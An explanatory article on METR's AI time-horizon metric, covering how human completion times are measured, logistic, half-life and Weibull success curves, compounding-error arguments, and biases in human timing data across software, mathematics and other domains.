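# Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty for AI outside software engineering

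## What a time horizon is and what it assumes

Researchers usually report an AI system's abilities as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. These scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, since 60% on one may be a greater achievement than 90% on another. In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, proposed a unit that could be used across many benchmarks, the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

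A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks and running AI models on the same tasks. Task length always means human completion time, which is how long a qualified person takes to finish the task to the required standard, or an expert's estimate of that time. A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

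METR's chart of time horizons against release dates soon became a regular part of public debate about AI. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to build support for a slowdown in AI development. The chart's meaning depends on AI failing more often at tasks that take people longer. METR found this pattern in software work, but it may not hold for mathematical proofs or legal briefs.

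### How METR times people and tests models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, uses 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 are from SWAA, a new collection of single steps in a software developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

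METR timed these tasks by paying people, called baseliners, to do them. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that suits quantities that differ by multiples (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers used their own estimates. METR compares a task's human time to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, because baseliners lack the background of someone already working on the project.

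Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. A program scored every attempt, and METR converted the score to success or failure. For tasks with graded scores, the threshold for success was a level that represents human performance.

### The success curve and its slope

For each model METR fits a success curve, which relates the probability of success *p* on a task to the task's human time *t*:

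p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the time horizon, and the slope β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's record of successes and failures. Human time enters as a logarithm, so going from 10 minutes to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20 hours.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.6, its predicted probability of success p on a two-hour task is 50%, because the difference of logarithms is zero. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the difference of the base-2 logarithms is 2, the product with β is 1.2, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the product is −1.2 and p is 23%.

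The example shows why a time horizon is not an upper limit on the length of tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, first describes the horizon in *METR Time Horizons* as "the longest task that the model can complete", but defines it correctly further down the page. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper and still completed several tasks of more than four hours. Conversely, the imaginary model above fails nearly a quarter of its 30-minute tasks.

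The slope is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In the example, the odds are 3.3 at 30 minutes, 1 at two hours and 0.3 at eight hours. Each doubling of human time divides the odds by exp(0.6), about 1.8, everywhere on the curve. The drop in percentage points depends on the starting success rate. One doubling lowers a 50% success rate to 35%, but a 95% rate only to 91%.

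METR's data imply a slope of roughly 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. The odds of success are 4 at 80% and 1 at 50%, so the natural log of the odds differs by 1.39. A fivefold difference in time is 2.32 doublings, and 1.39 divided by 2.32 is 0.6. Each doubling of task time divides the odds by 2.0 if the difference is fourfold and by 1.7 if it is sixfold.

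Slopes that other researchers report in different units can be compared by converting them to the odds factor per doubling of human time. A slope per tenfold increase in human time is first multiplied by 0.301, because a doubling covers that fraction of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 2 per tenfold increase becomes 0.6 per doubling, which again gives a factor of 1.8. If a study reports only success rates in bands of human time, the factor is the ratio of the odds in neighbouring bands. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how coding agents perform on the company's own research tasks, estimates that in October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% of tasks that take four to eight. The odds are 0.85 and 0.54, so the factor is about 1.6. The March figures, 23% and 13%, give a factor of 2.0. Both the success rates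 and the human times are OpenAI's estimates, so the agreement with METR is only loose support, but it comes from real work of a similar kind.

The table below keeps the horizon at two hours and changes only the slope.

| Odds factor per doubling | β | Success at 30 minutes | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
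| 1.2 | 0.18 | 59% | 50% | 41% | 37 seconds |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 77% | 50% | 23% | 24 minutes |
| 3.0 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50 minutes |

If the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.0 with each doubling of human time, the model succeeds equally often on tasks of every length and has no time horizon. At a factor of 1.2 it has one, but a small gain in success can lengthen it greatly. Suppose a model improves enough to raise its success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks at its horizon. Its horizon grows by about a quarter if the factor is 1.8, but more than doubles if the factor is 1.2.

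METR's original method fits a separate slope for each model. When Nguyen and Fithian made all models share one slope, predictions for held-out tasks improved on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. This is a reason to treat the slope mainly as a property of the task set.

### How well human time predicts success in software

When Kwa and colleagues averaged each METR task's success rate over all models and regressed it on the logarithm of human time, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, almost 17 doublings, and even a mediocre predictor will appear to fit well over so wide a range. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in success between the SWAA tasks, which take under a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks, so the difference between the two collections may account for part of the fit.

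Nguyen and Fithian examined how task difficulty varies with human completion time, using 228 tasks from METR's enlarged suite and 26 models. They inferred each task's latent difficulty from which models passed which tasks, then plotted it against human time. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 would have the odds of success fall about tenfold. They conclude that it is much easier for a model to advance from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They still judge human time a strong predictor on this suite overall.

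Human completion time predicts a model's average success rate well, but results on individual tasks can differ widely from that average. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore largely reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. Nguyen and Fithian measured the same effect across all the models. If human time were all that mattered, about 60% of model-task pairs should have produced the same result on every run, but 83% did. Something other than length also affects which tasks a model can do, and the fitted curve averages over it.

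The formula also treats each human time as exact, though it is an average over a few people or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The growth rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Kwa and colleagues were likewise more confident in the trend, a doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

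### Why METR chose human time

Kwa and colleagues wanted to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, which has a time horizon of two seconds, and the models of 2025. Existing benchmarks did not allow this, because models soon reach the top score on each one and the benchmarks share no common unit. Human time provides a common unit that people outside the field understand without explanation. It also relates test results to labour. For example, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

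Item-response theory, the statistical method from educational testing on which METR drew, estimates the difficulty of a question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This latent difficulty tracks failure well because it is derived from failures, but it has no natural unit. METR kept the logistic curve and replaced latent difficulty with human time. Human time is an intelligible unit, but it may diverge from the real difficulty, a risk that item-response theory does not run. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the paper, gives a reason to expect that it will not: agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

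Discussions of AI use human completion time both to predict which tasks AI will fail and to measure how much work a task contains. METR's example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems shows the difference. The problems contain a thousand hours of work, but METR regards them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split them among many workers. An AI that solved them all would save a thousand hours of labour without having shown that it can do anything harder than a one-hour problem. Human time can measure work even if it has no connection with AI failure, but it can predict failure only if AI success rates clearly fall as human time increases. The predictive use is the one in question outside software.

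### The limits METR sets on its own result

METR says that its tasks are primarily software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it expects horizons "to vary greatly across domains", by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its follow-up study in other fields found similar growth but different horizons. This variation is in *h*, and it is not a problem for the method. If models have a horizon of five minutes in some field and five hours in software, human time may still separate the tasks AI can do in that field from those it can't. The problem arises when β is close to zero, because human time then barely predicts which tasks AI can do, and a horizon computed for the field means very little, whatever its value.

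The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, have explicit success criteria, and produce results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks even after controlling for human time. So even within software, human completion time did not fully capture how difficult tasks were for models.

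The suite also has an upper limit on what it can measure reliably. When METR (2026) released the enlarged suite in January, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were still beyond the latest models. Two months later, METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling assumptions that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. It added that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer tasks remained too hard for the models. Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

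METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond the original kind of task. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. Models are still worse at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, although METR now rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are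 hard to verify.

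## Why longer tasks might be harder for AI

METR expects longer tasks to be harder for AI because agents seem to manage single actions better than long strings of them. Spelled out, the argument rests on four claims:

1. Tasks that take people longer contain more steps.
2. The steps depend on one another, so one error spoils the result.
3. An AI makes errors at about the same rate per step on every task.
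4. Whatever takes people time also exposes an AI to error.

If all four conditions hold, AI success must fall quickly as human time rises. An AI that gets 97% of its steps right has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of completing a chain of 20 dependent steps and a 30% chance of completing a chain of 40. Doubling the chain's length cuts the odds of success from 1.19 to 0.42, a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.8 per doubling in METR's software data. If the parts are instead independent and graded separately, the average score stays at 97% however many there are.

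*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps in a row a model can complete. The number is H = ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step and s is the required success rate. For a 50% success rate, a model can complete 23 steps at 97% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single questions, but it lets the model complete ten times as many steps. Progress on short tests could therefore slow while time horizons grow quickly. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects an error.

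### Steps and dependence

Software work often breaks into more steps as it gets longer, but a mathematical proof that depends on one idea may not. A mathematician might spend three weeks looking for the idea and then write out the proof in an afternoon. Those three weeks are a series of attempts, and a failed attempt only uses up time. Unlike a chain of steps that must all succeed, the search needs only one success, so more work makes success more likely. If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of producing the idea, the chance of finding it is 46% after 20 attempts and 70% after 40.

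Human time could still predict AI failure on proofs, because ideas that people rarely find may also be rare for AI. But the argument from accumulating errors is no reason to expect people and AI to have trouble finding the same ideas.

A long report may not need every section to be good. Suppose a report has 40 sections and an AI writes each one acceptably 97% of the time. A reader who grades the sections separately gives an average of 97%. A client who rejects the whole report over one bad section accepts 30% of such reports. A reader who tolerates one bad section in every 20 accepts 88% of reports, whether they have 20 sections or 40. The AI's work is the same in each case, so only the reader's standard determines how quickly success falls with length. Most real reports fall somewhere in between, because a wrong figure in the second chapter may carry through to the conclusions, while a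 clumsy paragraph affects only its own page.

Even in a true chain, an error is fatal only if nobody corrects it. A programmer whose code fails a test, for example, fixes the code. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long sequences of simple reasoning steps, describes accuracy falling rapidly with length even when the plan is trivial or supplied in advance, and attributes the fall to compounding errors. Its puzzles favour this explanation, though, because their difficulty comes mainly from their length.

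*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) disputes that compounding errors must make a model fail on long chains of steps. The test was to compute MD5, a checksum in which a small error anywhere normally makes the answer wrong. The computation took 196 steps, and each tool call depended on earlier ones. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat each basic operation and compared the answers. Repetition takes more computation but lowers the error rate per step, and Sinha and colleagues' formula shows how much a small reduction in that rate lengthens the chains a model can complete.

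### The rate of error

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model therefore had all the knowledge it needed and the whole plan, and only had to carry it out. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

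The error rate rose as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level because of the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Earlier mistakes in the record make a model more likely to make another, whereas people usually improve at a repetitive task with practice.

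Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were largely unaffected. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four additions in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. At a constant error rate, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps means about one error in 3,000 steps. Such a model would complete 40 of these steps about 99% of the time. If it still fails at long realistic tasks, at least a few of their steps must be much harder than looking up a number.

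The argument also assumes that the error rate per step is similar across tasks, which is its weakest claim. A chain of 100 steps at 99.9% accuracy succeeds 90% of the time, while a chain of 20 steps at 90% accuracy succeeds only 12% of the time. If step accuracy varies this much, the longer task can easily be the one more likely to succeed. METR has suggested why it might vary. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, METR speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of tasks, because these have "a precise, checkable specification" or because AI companies already train on similar work.

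Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, an AI's repeated attempts at the same task end the same way much more often than human time alone would predict. This also suggests that the failures are not just random slips at a common rate, since repeated attempts would then often end differently. Either error rates differ greatly between tasks of the same length, or many failures come from a particular step that the model cannot do at all. If the second explanation is right, longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain such a step, but the model would also fail a short task that contains one.

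### Time and difficulty in human testing

The remaining claim is that the time a task takes a human measures how many chances an AI has to make a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out exceptions in both directions. People can very quickly solve some problems of spatial reasoning and intuitive physics that AI cannot solve, and AI can quickly do rote mathematics that would take people an extremely long time. Copying and other routine work add hours for a person but little that an AI is likely to get wrong.

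Time and difficulty are separate quantities even when only people take the test. In the Rasch model, the simplest version of item-response theory, the log of the odds of a right answer is the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, and time does not appear. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden added time in 2007 with a framework that models speed and accuracy together. Each person has an ability and a speed, and each question has a difficulty and a time intensity, which is how long it tends to take. The log of a person's response time is the question's time intensity minus the person's speed, plus random variation. The framework estimates how strongly difficulty and time intensity are correlated in a given test, rather than assuming that they are.

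A test designer has reason to record both how long a task takes people and how often they succeed. Adding up 50 two-digit numbers takes several minutes, and most careful adults get it right. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer within seconds that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The puzzle is harder than the sum and takes less time. METR's method would not capture this kind of difficulty because it averages only the times of successful attempts. If nine in ten people fail a puzzle and the tenth solves it in two minutes, it counts as a two-minute task.

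Nguyen and Fithian apply the same separation to METR's tasks. In their model, a task's difficulty for AI has three parts: a curve that depends on human time, an adjustment shared by a family of related tasks, and a remainder specific to the task. They write that if the curve were flat while difficulty still varied widely, either difficulty would be hard to predict or researchers would not yet have found the right predictor. Their curve rises over most of METR's range, but they see no prior reason for it to keep the same shape for tasks longer than 30 hours, the upper end of the current suite.

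### Half-lives and Weibull curves

Ord put the argument from steps into its simplest mathematical form. He borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need. Its chance of success p on a task of human time t then decays like a radioactive sample:

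p = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the agent's half-life, which is also its time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The formula follows if a task consists of many steps of equal length, each with the same independent chance of failure, and the agent must complete all of them. An agent that can do a day's work may therefore be unable to do two days' work, because each additional step is another chance to fail.

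Ord tested the idea against METR's published curves. A constant hazard implies that the horizon at 80% success is 0.32 times the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By eye, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of steps and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

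Under a constant hazard of failure, each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 1 + 1/p, where p is the success rate at the shorter length. This factor is always greater than 2, and it is 3 when p = 50%. In METR's data the factor is about 1.8, so success falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of exponential decay:

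p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long the agent typically lasts, and k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of its one-hour tasks succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks, so its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.9. For people, k was about 0.37, so their success rate falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. As models improved, the hazard shrank at every point of the task, while k hardly changed.

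The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull gives a horizon at 99% success that is only a twentieth as long. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that horizons at 99% success, a level that much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

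### Counting dependent steps

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, take the number of dependent steps as the basic quantity and let human time determine it. Their survey of work tasks across occupations found a nearly flat success curve, and the model gives one possible explanation. Suppose that a task of human time T contains N critical actions that the AI must complete without a fatal error, where

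N = N₀ · T^γ

N₀ is the number of dependent steps in a task that takes one unit of time, and γ sets how fast that number grows with task length. If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps. If γ is 0.25, it has only 1.8 times as many, and the rest of the extra time goes into work that can contain errors without ruining the result.

On each attempt, the AI can perform some number of critical actions, B, before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if B is at least N. B varies between attempts, and Mertens and colleagues assume that its logarithm follows a logistic distribution with spread σ. The success curve is then exactly the logistic curve that METR fits, with a slope of −γ/σ per tenfold increase in human time. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the slope is −2, so the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time human time doubles, as in METR's software data.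 With γ = 0.25 and the same σ, the odds fall by a factor of 1.2.

Mertens and colleagues read a flat curve as a sign that longer tasks in a field are not much more sequential than shorter ones. This fits the example of the long report, but it assumes that σ is similar across fields, because the slope depends only on the ratio of γ to σ. A γ of 1 with a σ of 2 produces the same flat curve as a γ of 0.25 with a σ of 0.5. With the first pair, longer tasks would be fully sequential, and half of the AI's attempts would end more than 150 times earlier or later than the typical one. Such a large spread is hard to believe if it comes from chance alone, but easier to believe if tasks that take humans equally long differ greatly in how error-prone their steps are. Mertens and colleagues present the step model as one possible foundation for their curve, and their survey results do not rely on it.

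### Why a curve across tasks cannot show how risk changes within one

The half-life, Weibull and step models all describe what happens to an AI as it works through a task, but the data come from attempts at different tasks of different lengths, not from the same task at two lengths. A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard, and the AI has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

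| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Constant hazard that matches the one-hour figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The AI's hazard stays constant within each task, but the column for all tasks makes it appear to fall as the AI works, because success at eight hours is four times what a constant hazard predicts. Nearly all attempts at the long hard tasks fail, so the successes at eight hours come almost entirely from easy tasks, where the hazard is low from the start.

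Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves how general it is in a November 2026 preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the odds of success on METR's logistic curve fall by a factor of 2 or less each time task length doubles, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly. So can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards or, if the factor is below 2, falling hazards. The same applies to a Weibull curve with k below 1. Zhao also simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. A k of 0.6 had convinced Ord that hazards decline.

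Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affect what a time horizon means. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss separates the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from the chance on a random task of that length. Moss estimates that the choice between them changes the horizon at 80% success by about a factor of ten.

Running an AI on the same task more than once can help show whether its hazard rises, falls or stays constant during the task. Suppose the AI in the example attempts each four-hour task twice, so that succeeding both times means getting through eight hours of hazard. If the hazard is constant, the chance of two successes at four hours equals the chance of one success at eight hours, and both are 25% in the example. If the hazard rises during a task, one success at eight hours is less likely than two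 at four hours, because the hazard is highest in the later hours. Two successes at four hours then match one success at some length shorter than eight hours. If the hazard falls, the matching length is longer than eight hours. Zhao measures the distance from the original length to the matching length in doublings of human time, so 1 means a constant hazard and anything less means a rising one.

Zhao found no model in METR's public data whose 95% interval lay entirely above 1, so repeated runs give no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, which include o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates from separate batches of runs were between 0.24 and 0.43, with every interval below 1. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the models' hazard rises during a task, as Sinha and colleagues saw in their running totals. The evidence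 is weaker in the later release, where none of the ten strongest models had an interval below 1 when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with baseliners.

Zhao's method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. If they are wrong, a low value on Zhao's scale may mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. An AI that always solves some tasks and never solves others would score zero whatever happened within each task, and Nguyen and Fithian measured 83% agreement between runs, which is fairly close to that pattern. Zhao also states in the preprint that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, but reports having checked the proofs personally.

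Zhao proposes to settle the question by stopping models at several points in the same task, with many runs for each point, and by planting errors along the way to see whether the models recover. Sinha and colleagues have done something similar with running totals. Legal briefs and proofs would be harder to divide this way, since a proof stopped halfway often has no result to grade.

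## How human times are obtained and how errors in them change the result

Ord, Hamilton and Zhao all based their curves on METR's human times, most of which METR got by paying people to do the tasks. Few other researchers have paid for timings on that scale. The rest reuse times recorded for another purpose, or ask a person or a language model for an estimate.

| Source of human times | Whose time | Failed attempts | Likely bias |
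|---|---|---|---|
| Timed baseliners | Hired professionals who are new to the project | Left out, unless researchers correct for them | Too short on tasks that many people fail |
| Expert estimates | A qualified person the expert imagines | Usually ignored | Large random error |
| Contest clocks | Trained contestants | Wrong answers still use up time | The clock covers the whole paper, so someone must guess the time per question |
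| Public leaderboards | The quickest of many volunteers | Not recorded | Too short for the quickest, too long for late starters |
| Workers' recollection | Someone experienced in the job | Usually ignored | Large random error, and possible influence from seeing the AI's answer |
| Language models' estimates | A loosely specified "expert" | Ignored | May follow how hard the task looks to a model |

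The effect on the success curve depends on how the error varies from task to task. If every recorded time is twice the true time, every horizon is also twice too long, but the slope and growth rate are correct. An error that depends on task length also changes the slope and growth rate. If the recorded time is proportional to t^a, where t is the true time, the fitted slope is β/a instead of the true slope β. With a = 2, a true doubling of task time looks like a quadrupling, so the curve looks flatter than it is and horizons seem to double in half the time.

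### Whose time it is

On a small set of issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The AI models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted and about as well as the contractors' times predicted. An employer choosing between an AI and a new freelancer needs the contractor's time, while one choosing between an AI and its own staff needs the maintainer's. The ratio between the two groups' times varies so much from issue to issue that changing the group also changes which issues count as long.

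Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Most of the baseliners did attend one of the world's top 100 universities. If such people are faster than other professionals by a constant factor, METR's horizons are too short by that factor, but the slope is unaffected. The slope would change only if their advantage varied with task length.

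An error of that kind may explain an odd result in the original METR paper. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. When these estimates were used as human times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may understate a contractor's time more on easier issues than on harder ones. The recorded times would then be too spread out, and a value of 2 for a would account for the whole difference.

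Estimates can also be too close together, which makes a curve look too steep. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used times that its author, Thomas Kwa, remembered from practising for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. The slope was much steeper than on METR's own tasks. The two slopes would match only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times. METR thinks that unlikely, so most of the difference is probably real.

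### Failed attempts

On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR's baseliners made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. Only the successful attempts count towards human time. People who would have taken longest probably gave up more often, so the recorded times may be too short for hard tasks. When nobody succeeded at a task, METR used a researcher's estimate, so estimates are more common for tasks people struggled with.

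For some other benchmarks METR corrected for failure. The corrected time is the total that people would spend if one person after another tried the task until somebody succeeded. If people succeed with probability s, a successful attempt takes t₁ and a failed one takes t₀, then

corrected time = t₁ + t₀ · (1 − s) / s

If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the expected time to succeed is t₁/s, the time for one attempt divided by the success rate. A two-minute puzzle that nine in ten people fail would then count as a 20-minute task. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer's graphical interface, people succeed 72% of the time, so METR multiplied every task's time by 1.4. This raises the time horizon but doesn't change the slope.

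The correction matters much more in mathematics. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives high-school students three hours for 15 questions, so only the time for the whole paper is known. Kwa, who had sat the exam four times, estimated how test-takers should divide their time. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and that the others are spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale, which gives about five minutes for the shortest and 24 minutes for the longest. He then estimated how often a contestant among roughly the top 250 in the United States would answer each question correctly, from 98% for the first to 10% for the last. Dividing each question's time by its success rate leaves the first at about five minutes but raises the last to about four hours.

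Correcting the times for how often contestants fail widens their range from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold, and most of the wider range comes from one person's judgement of the failure rates. If an AI's odds of success fell a hundredfold between the first question and the last, they would fall by a factor of 7 for each doubling of the uncorrected times and 2.3 for each doubling of the corrected ones. Because human failure rate is itself a measure of difficulty, a curve fitted to corrected times also partly tests whether AI fails the questions that people fail, however long they take.

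The human times for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, come from even fewer people. Kwa worked through practice questions himself, without a calculator, until he had four examples in each grade, and answered 24 of 28 correctly. He fitted a distribution of times to each grade and adjusted it by his success rate in that grade. He had qualified for the national olympiad rounds three times, so a typical student would take longer.

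METR did not apply the correction to its own suite, because many baseliners failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as lacking relevant expertise or not trying hard enough. METR acknowledges that this may make its software horizons too short compared with those in other fields. Comparing the software horizon with the AIME horizon therefore mixes two definitions of human time.

### How often people succeed

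People also fail long tasks more often. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the success curve that METR fitted to its baseliners' attempts. The baseliners' odds of success fall by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling of task length, and their horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is 98 minutes. GPT-5's odds fall by a factor of 1.8, but its horizon is 137 minutes. GPT-5 had therefore already passed the baseliners by horizon, METR's usual measure, even though they did better on the longest tasks.

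The post proposes measuring AI against people's actual reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. For GPT-5 that is 269 minutes. GPT-5 succeeds more often than the baseliners on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The post argues that a fixed 50% standard is too strict for very long tasks, because extending the human curve to month-long tasks gives people a success rate of only about 3%.

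This measure becomes unreliable when the two curves have nearly the same slope, because they may then cross only at an extremely long task length or not at all. As tasks get longer, Claude Opus 4.5's odds of success fall by almost the same factor as the baseliners', which gives the 444 billion minutes in the title, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against taking this figure literally and calculates that Claude's human-relative horizon would drop to 36 minutes if people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%. The measure needs a good estimate of how often motivated experts complete long tasks, and METR doubts that its baseliners had enough incentive for their results to provide one.

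### Public leaderboards

Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical problems for people to solve by writing programs. It times solvers from when each problem is published and lists the fastest. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) uses 50 recent problems, and AI models fail more often on the ones that take people longer. The paper sets each problem's human time to the geometric mean of its five fastest solve times, then repeats the calculation with other numbers of solvers. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. The model's attempts are the same in every row, and the last column is calculated from the two horizons.

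| Fastest solvers averaged | Typical human time per problem (hours) | Horizon at 50% success (hours) | Horizon at 80% success (hours) | Odds factor per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
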